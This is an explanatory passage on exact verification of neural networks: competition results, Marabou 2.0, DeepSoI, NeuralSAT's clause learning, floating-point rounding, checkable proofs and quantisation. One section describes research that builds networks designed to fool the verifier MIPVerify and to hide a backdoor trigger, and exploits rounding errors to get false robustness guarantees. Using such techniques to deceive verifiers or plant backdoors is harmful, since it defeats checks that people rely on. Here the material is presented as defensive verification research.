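The number of parameters (weights and biases) poorly predicts which networks are hard to verify. The transformers are by far the smallest networks in the table, yet they account for 77 of the unsolved instances. A transformer multiplies values together and uses other functions besides ReLUs, so fixing its ReLUs doesn't make it linear. Alpha-beta-CROWN can split on these other functions too, but each split only makes its approximation of them closer.

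ACT, which came tenth overall, reported a much better result on the transformers, claiming proofs for all 200 instances. The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN, who proposed this benchmark, had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal a verifier that gives false proofs. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. Its result needs independent confirmation before anyone treats these networks as solved.

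CORA's high share of solved instances is also misleading because most were solved by finding an adversarial example. Alpha-beta-CROWN found one for 127 of the 180 images and proved only 25 of the other 53 robust within 30 seconds. The benchmark's networks are fully connected and have at most 1,750 ReLUs, far fewer than MIPVerify's largest network, although not all of them were trained for robustness.

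Three traffic-sign networks had about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, most or all of which were either −1 or 1. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances on these networks, and no tool proved any of the other nine robust.

At the other extreme, the largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances, with time limits averaging 20 minutes. However, the properties varied widely, and some allowed only a single pixel to change. Other very large networks had few inputs. The biggest image-generating network had 68 million parameters and five inputs, and a network with 67 million parameters had only two. As the theory from the first section suggests, even a large network can be manageable if it has few inputs.

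### How much the solved share means

One can read these results as evidence of very large progress. In 2017, Reluplex timed out on 52 of 90 L-infinity runs on a digit classifier with 72 ReLUs. Nine years later, the best tools answer most queries on residual networks with millions of parameters in under two minutes. Training made those networks somewhat easier to verify, and a yes-or-no query is easier than a search for the minimum, but neither difference comes close to explaining the change.

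The progress also shows on problems deliberately made harder. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites older networks so that stable ReLUs become unstable, without changing the networks' output. The top two tools solved all 120 of its instances. Another benchmark turns random 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof, and four tools solved all 100 instances. This doesn't conflict with the theory, because the formulas have at most 100 variables, which is small for a modern SAT solver.

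A less favourable reading is that people chose the benchmarks partly because verifiers could handle them. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed seven of the benchmarks, including the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet ones. They made the transformers shallow and narrow, replaced the main part of an object-detection network with a much smaller one, and kept only two of the four CIFAR-100 networks from an earlier year. Participants also vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and they may tune their tools for each one. Nearly a third of the instances (1,080) come from a sentence classifier with 128 ReLUs. Without those instances, the share that alpha-beta-CROWN solved falls from 94% to 91%.

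But some of the selection made the benchmarks harder. For the transformers and residual networks, the developers removed the images that CROWN could verify without a search, so the solved shares would probably have been higher on unselected images. The overall figure of 94% therefore reflects choices that made the benchmarks easier as well as harder, and it isn't an estimate of how many real networks a tool can verify.

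The certified-training benchmark provides a better estimate because its preparation began with complete test sets. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a recent certified method and ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5%. The time-out rate was highest, at 14.3%, for a wide network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The time-outs alone took more than 830 hours. He then chose 60 instances, heavily over-representing difficult ones, which is why only 63% were solved in the competition.

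Even the 5% figure applies only to networks whose training kept their bounds tight. On the adversarially trained teachers of Melis and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN proved none of the first ten images robust in the same time. The less favourable reading is therefore correct for networks not trained for verification, but exact methods now settle most queries on networks that were, at radii up to 8/255 on small colour photographs.

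### Fixed radii and minimum distances

Every competition instance fixes the allowed inputs, so the results show how well tools answer yes-or-no queries. One can compute a minimum adversarial distortion by calling such a tool repeatedly at different radii, as Bosman and colleagues did with a branch-and-bound verifier. This search may not finish, even with a tool that solves a large share of competition instances.

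Experiments by Bunel and colleagues suggest why. They varied the size and properties of a small network and found that every solver took much longer when a property held or failed by only a small margin. In a binary search, the margin shrinks with each step, because the smallest value of f approaches zero as the radius approaches the minimum distortion. The last few queries can therefore be far harder than a typical competition instance, even on the same network and image.

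## SMT solvers after Reluplex, rounding errors and checkable proofs

SMT-based solvers developed after Reluplex get much of their speed from the kind of bound propagation that alpha-beta-CROWN uses. The Reluplex team rewrote their solver from scratch and released it in 2019 as Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a second version that no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default.

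### Bounds for the whole network

Reluplex tightened bounds using one equation or one ReLU at a time, without using the network's layer structure. The first version of Marabou also wrote the bounds on each hidden unit as weighted sums of the inputs, which lets opposite terms cancel. Marabou 2.0 by default runs a backward pass like CROWN's, and repeats it whenever the search reaches a new state, starting from the tightest bounds found so far. The search then uses the new bounds, so one split can determine whether many other ReLUs are active or inactive.

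Each split also takes less computation. For a ReLU with input z and output h, Marabou 2.0 adds a variable a = h − z, which can't be negative. Setting a's upper bound to 0 makes the ReLU active, because h then equals z. Setting h's upper bound to 0 makes it inactive. Either way, the solver changes only a bound and doesn't have to add an equation, which would force it to recompute the simplex tableau from scratch. Wu and colleagues report that avoiding this recomputation cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

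### Searching by total violation

Reluplex repaired violated ReLUs one at a time, and each repair could break another. Marabou 2.0 instead uses DeepSoI, which tries to reduce the total violation of all the ReLUs. A ReLU's violation is the gap between its output h and max(0, z), where z is its input. If the total is zero, every ReLU holds and the solver has found an actual input to the network.

A linear program can't minimise this total directly, because each gap depends on the ReLU's state. DeepSoI therefore picks a provisional state for each ReLU and counts the violation as h − z if that state is active or h if it is inactive, which makes the total linear. Unlike a case split, the provisional state adds no constraint, so the solver can change it without backtracking.

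As an example, suppose the input x of the two-ReLU network from the beginning can be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The network has h1 = max(0, x − 0.2) and h2 = max(0, −x − 0.1), and its label flips when 2·h1 + h2 reaches 0.3.

1. DeepSoI provisionally treats both ReLUs as inactive and minimises h1 + h2 within the triangles. Because 2·h1 + h2 must be at least 0.3, the smallest possible total is 0.15.
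2. It switches the first ReLU to active and minimises (h1 − z1) + h2. The total is now zero at x = 0.35, where h1 is 0.15 and h2 is 0. This is an adversarial example.

DeepSoI chooses these switches partly at random. If it can't bring the total to zero, Marabou splits on the ReLU that has had the largest effect on the total. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI is guaranteed to converge to a solution if one exists and that it consistently outperformed the Reluplex procedure in practice.

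### Dividing the work between processors

Marabou can also divide a query into independent parts and run them on different processors. The first version tried a query with a short time limit and, if time ran out, divided the input region into smaller ones and tried each with a longer limit. This could save time even on one processor, because smaller regions have tighter bounds.

With 64 processor cores, the 2019 version of Marabou solved all 180 queries in its ACAS Xu test set within two hours. By default, Marabou 2.0 divides the input region only if the network has at most ten inputs, and otherwise it splits on ReLUs. It can also run the same query on several processors with different random seeds, since DeepSoI may finish faster with some seeds than with others.

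### How much faster Marabou became

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications. Each query ran on one processor core with a limit of one hour of processor time. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries (57%) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35%). Its median peak memory use was 57 MB, compared with 604 MB for the old version.

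These figures understate the progress since Reluplex, because the early version of Marabou already used bounds for the whole network. There is no equally clear figure for the gain over Reluplex itself. The 2019 comparison plots running times on ACAS Xu, with Marabou running on four processor cores, but gives no average speed-up.

Marabou is also flexible enough to answer questions that don't fit the usual form of a robustness query. Wu and colleagues describe using it to check for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. The query contains one copy of the robot's neural network for each time step and requires the last state to equal the first. Marabou found loops that gradient-based searches had missed, and some of the loops it found also occurred on real robots.

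### Learning from failed splits

Modern SAT solvers depend heavily on clause learning. When a set of choices fails, the solver works out which of them caused the failure and stores a rule, called a clause, that forbids that combination for the rest of the search. Planet recorded conflicts this way but never recomputed its bounds during the search. Marabou 2.0 did recompute bounds, but it did not yet have full clause learning.

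NeuralSAT combines the two. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, built it around the standard algorithm of SMT solvers, with the same kind of linear bounds as alpha-beta-CROWN. The search works as follows:

1. NeuralSAT estimates how much a split on each undecided ReLU would improve the output bounds, picks a promising one and gives it a state.
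2. It applies the stored clauses, which may force other ReLUs into a particular state.
3. It checks the resulting constraints with a linear program and computes new bounds. If the bounds show that other ReLUs are now stable, it fixes those too.
4. If it finds a contradiction, it traces the cause, stores a new clause and backtracks.

Duong and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with five ReLUs and these rules:

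- If ReLU 1 is active, ReLU 2 is active.
- If ReLU 2 is active, ReLU 4 is active.
- If ReLU 1 is active and ReLU 5 is inactive, ReLU 3 is active.
- ReLUs 3 and 4 can't both be active.

Suppose the third choice in the search made ReLU 5 inactive and the sixth makes ReLU 1 active. The first three rules then force ReLUs 2, 4 and 3 to be active, which contradicts the last rule. NeuralSAT therefore learns that ReLU 1 must be inactive whenever ReLU 5 is. The fourth and fifth choices did not contribute to the contradiction, so NeuralSAT returns directly to the third choice and uses the new rule to make ReLU 1 inactive without guessing. Reluplex could also undo several splits at once, but NeuralSAT keeps the learned rule for the rest of the search.

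NeuralSAT also restarts if it has explored 300 branches or run for 50 seconds. It discards its current choices and starts again in a different order, but keeps every clause it has learned.

### What clause learning contributes

Duong and colleagues tested the restarts on 60 difficult queries about CIFAR-10 networks with 9,000 to 49,000 ReLUs. NeuralSAT proved 58 of them within half an hour each with up to three restarts, and 38 without restarts.

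They present this as evidence for clause learning, because a restart without learned clauses would only repeat the search in another order. However, both versions of NeuralSAT learned clauses. The new order alone could have helped, since a hard query may become much easier if the solver happens to split on the right ReLU first. The median number of choices fell by only 9%. The result shows that restarts help this solver, but not how much the learned clauses contribute.

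Duong and colleagues also argue that clauses become more powerful as networks grow. In their largest network, which has 62,464 ReLUs, the average clause involved 16 of them, and a clause of that length rules out 2^62,448 activation patterns. But the share of patterns that a clause removes depends only on its length, not on the size of the network. For a clause with 16 ReLUs, the share is one in 65,536, and many of those patterns could never have occurred.

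The results of the comparison with other verifiers are mixed. The table shows how many true properties each tool proved within 15 minutes per query, or 30 minutes for the last row.

| Networks | ReLUs | Properties known to hold | alpha-beta-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 139 | 139 | 137 | 138 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 500–1,500 | 56 | 56 | 34 | 35 |
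| CIFAR-10, mostly convolutional | 17,000–62,000 | 149 | 148 | 144 | – |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 11,000 | 49 | 49 | 38 | – |
| CIFAR-10, difficult queries | 9,000–49,000 | 60 | 60 | 58 | – |

Marabou and NeuralSAT performed almost equally where both ran. Marabou produced no results on the larger networks, and it stopped with errors on at least one set of them, so the comparison can't show how much clause learning would have helped it there. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which doesn't learn clauses, proved more than NeuralSAT in every row. Its developers had tuned about ten settings for each benchmark, while Duong and colleagues tuned none, so part of its lead may come from tuning. Using mixed-integer programming may also have helped it on the small MNIST networks.

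Clause learning therefore looks like a useful addition to fast bounds, but these results suggest that the bounds matter more.

### Reluplex on convolutional networks

*Conv-Reluplex*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, instead extends the original Reluplex to convolutional networks, whose early layers extract features from an image and whose last layers use them to choose a label. The method passes only the last, fully connected layers to Reluplex, which searches for a small change to the features that alters the label. A separate step then tries to construct an image that would produce the changed features.

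One MNIST network has more than 4,000 ReLUs in total and classifies 94.98% of digits correctly, but Reluplex only had to handle its fully connected part. For an image of a 6, Reluplex proved that no feature change of up to 0.2 altered the label. At 0.3, it found a change that altered the label to 5.

A proof of this kind applies to the features and doesn't give a safe radius for the pixels, because a slight change to an image may alter some features by more than 0.2. An adversarial example in the features also doesn't always correspond to a real image. Xu and colleagues discard the example if the linear program that reconstructs the image has no solution. When a solution exists, the program keeps the pixels within the valid range but doesn't keep them close to the original image, so the result isn't a minimally distorted adversarial example.

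They used the reconstructed images for adversarial training. Accuracy on separate images made the same way rose from 0% to 99.65%, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell by 0.09 percentage points. They also reran Reluplex on one image each of a 1, a 3 and a 6. At a feature radius of 0.6, the retrained network no longer had adversarial examples for the 3 or the 6, but the 1 could still be altered so that the network classified it as a 7 or a 9.

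Xu and colleagues report no running times, compare their method with no other verifier, and acknowledge that it can handle only fairly small networks. Their experiment shows that Reluplex can help produce training images, but it isn't evidence that the solver scales to convolutional networks.

### Rounding and wrong verdicts

All these solvers are exact only if their arithmetic is accurate. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. The order of additions can therefore change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

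Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is much slower. Rounding errors can accumulate over many pivots, so Reluplex measured the error and restored the tableau whenever it exceeded 0.000001. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee sound results. MIPVerify has the same weakness because its solver, Gurobi, also uses floating-point arithmetic.

The verifier may make mistakes about the ideal network, which computes with exact real numbers. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so it may behave differently from the ideal one. A flawless proof about the ideal network would rule out the verifier's mistakes but not this difference.

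Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can produce false guarantees for ordinary trained networks. They ran MIPVerify on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For certain images, MIPVerify reported that no adversarial example existed within the radius, but Jia and Rinard found one that fooled the network when it was run. They considered five implementations of the same convolutional layers, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. Each had its own pattern of rounding errors, so an image that fools a network on one machine may not fool it on another.

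Jia and Rinard had searched for the affected images, whose scores were so close to a tie that rounding could decide the label, so these cases tell us little about how often verifiers are wrong on ordinary test images. Rounding probably has little practical effect on a computed minimum adversarial distortion. The search does approach a tie as it nears the minimum, but an error of about a millionth in the scores would usually change the answer by far less than the 0.001 tolerance that Carlini and colleagues used.

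The risk is much greater if someone designs a network to deceive the verifier. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks whose real behaviour differed greatly from what MIPVerify reported. In their simplest test, every network had an adversarial example, but MIPVerify reported that none did, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver. They also showed that such a network can give an otherwise normal classifier a hidden backdoor, an input pattern that triggers behaviour its maker has chosen.

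This matters if an authority certifies networks that other people submit. Zombori and colleagues found that adding very small random changes to the weights defeats their attack, but they expect other attacks to be possible and conclude that exact verification has to account for every detail of the computation. Jia and Rinard also reject ad hoc fixes, because a verifier that ignores rounding gives no guarantee against a malicious opponent.

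### Proofs that a second program can check

A user can easily check an adversarial example, but a solver normally gives no evidence for a verdict of "robust", so the user has to trust thousands of lines of optimised code.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* by making Marabou write a proof that a simpler program can check. The proof is a tree with a branch for each case split in the search, and every leaf has to contain a contradiction.

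Their example is a small network with inputs x1 and x2:

- z1 = x1 − x2 and h1 = max(0, z1)
- z2 = −2·h1 and y = max(0, z2)

The query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 if x1 is between 2 and 3 and x2 is between −1 and 1. The proof has three leaves:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| inactive | not split | z1 must be at most 0, but x1 − x2 is at least 1 |
| active | inactive | y must be 0, but the query requires at least 0.25 |
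| active | active | z2 must be at least 0, but −2(x1 − x2) is at most −2 |

For the third leaf, Marabou stores a list of multipliers that tell the checker how to combine the equations. The relevant equations are x1 − x2 − z1 = 0, −2·h1 − z2 = 0 and z1 − h1 = 0. Multiplying them by −2, 1 and −2 and adding the results gives

−2·x1 + 2·x2 − z2 = 0.

The left-hand side is largest when x1 = 2, x2 = 1 and z2 = 0, where it equals −2. It can therefore never be 0, so the leaf has no solution. The checker only has to do the multiplication and addition, regardless of how Marabou found the multipliers.

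Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever such a system of linear constraints has no solution. Simplex already forms combinations of the original equations as it pivots, so Marabou only has to record them. For each variable, it keeps one list of multipliers for deriving the current lower limit and another for the upper limit. When a limit tightens, Marabou updates the corresponding list instead of storing a new proof for every step.

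Some bounds depend on the ReLU and don't follow from the equations alone. For example, if h = max(0, z) and h is at most 5, then z is also at most 5. Marabou records these bounds as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it follows from one of a fixed set of rules.

### What the proofs add and what they leave out

Isac and colleagues ran the proof-producing version of Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries, and it returned "no solution" for 113. Recording the proofs increased running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a proof usually took considerably less time than solving the query. They had turned off some of Marabou's bound tightening because proof production didn't support it yet, so the full slowdown may be greater than 5.7%.

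The proofs can be large, as the complexity results suggest. The 113 proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total, an average of about 13,000 each.

The checker accepted 97 of the 113 proofs in full and rejected 77 leaves in the other 16. Isac and colleagues ran cvc5, a general SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, on the rejected leaves. It confirmed in less than 20 seconds each that none of them had a solution. Marabou's verdicts had therefore been right, although some of its multipliers were wrong.

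This suggests a practical way around the slowness of exact arithmetic. General SMT solvers are far too slow to verify a whole network, but here a fast solver had already divided the problem into easy pieces, and the slower solver had to check only the few where rounding errors had invalidated the proof.

*Marabou 2.0* describes the proof checker as part of Marabou. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that a verdict is only as reliable as the checker, which should ideally be proved correct itself. Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 that a formally verified checker with precise arithmetic was under development. In the 2022 experiments, Marabou also simplified each query before it began recording the proof, so the checker would have missed any error in that step.

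Proof production has so far covered only some of Marabou's features, and in 2024 it did not work with parallel solving. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) tries to extend it to verifiers that use abstraction, which replaces a network with a simpler approximation. *PICID* (2025) uses proofs to guide clause learning, as Isac and colleagues had suggested. The multipliers recorded in a proof show which bounds produced a contradiction, so the solver can leave unrelated splits out of the clause, which could make the search faster.

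Even a perfect proof checker would certify only the ideal network, computed in real-number arithmetic. It would catch a verifier's false result about that network, but it could not detect cases where rounding makes the deployed network behave differently.

### Verifying the network that actually runs

A guarantee about the deployed network has to account for the rounding errors in its arithmetic. SMT solvers can in principle model floating-point arithmetic exactly, but Jia and Rinard note that the solvers used for neural networks don't, because it would be too slow.

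A faster option is for the verifier to round lower bounds down and upper bounds up after each operation, which leaves room for the network's own rounding errors. According to Jia and Rinard, some incomplete verifiers already do this for networks that compute their weighted sums directly. If such a verifier proves an image robust, the result also holds for the deployed network. However, the wider bounds may leave more queries undecided, and more complicated ways of computing convolutions need a separate analysis. Jia and Rinard expected the method to extend to these but said its effectiveness remained to be studied.

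Quantised networks avoid floating-point rounding by using integers. Quantisation replaces each weight and intermediate value with a multiple of a fixed step, which can be stored as an integer. As long as the numbers stay within the allowed range, integer addition gives the same result in any order and on any processor. Developers already quantise networks to run them on small devices, because integer arithmetic needs less memory and computation.

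Quantisation changes the network, so a proof about the original version doesn't carry over. Suppose a label depends on whether 0.35·x1 − 0.30·x2 is positive. At x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 1, the result is 0.015. If we round both weights to the nearest multiple of 0.25, they both become 0.25, and the result drops to −0.025, which changes the label. Real networks use much finer steps, but rounding can still change the label when the scores are nearly tied.

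The verifier therefore has to model the quantised computation. Wu and colleagues describe work that does this with Marabou by adding constraints for rounding and for clipping values to the allowed range. If these constraints match the integer program exactly, the query describes the network that actually runs. The solver can still make numerical errors of its own, so a complete guarantee would also need a proof that a reliable checker can confirm.
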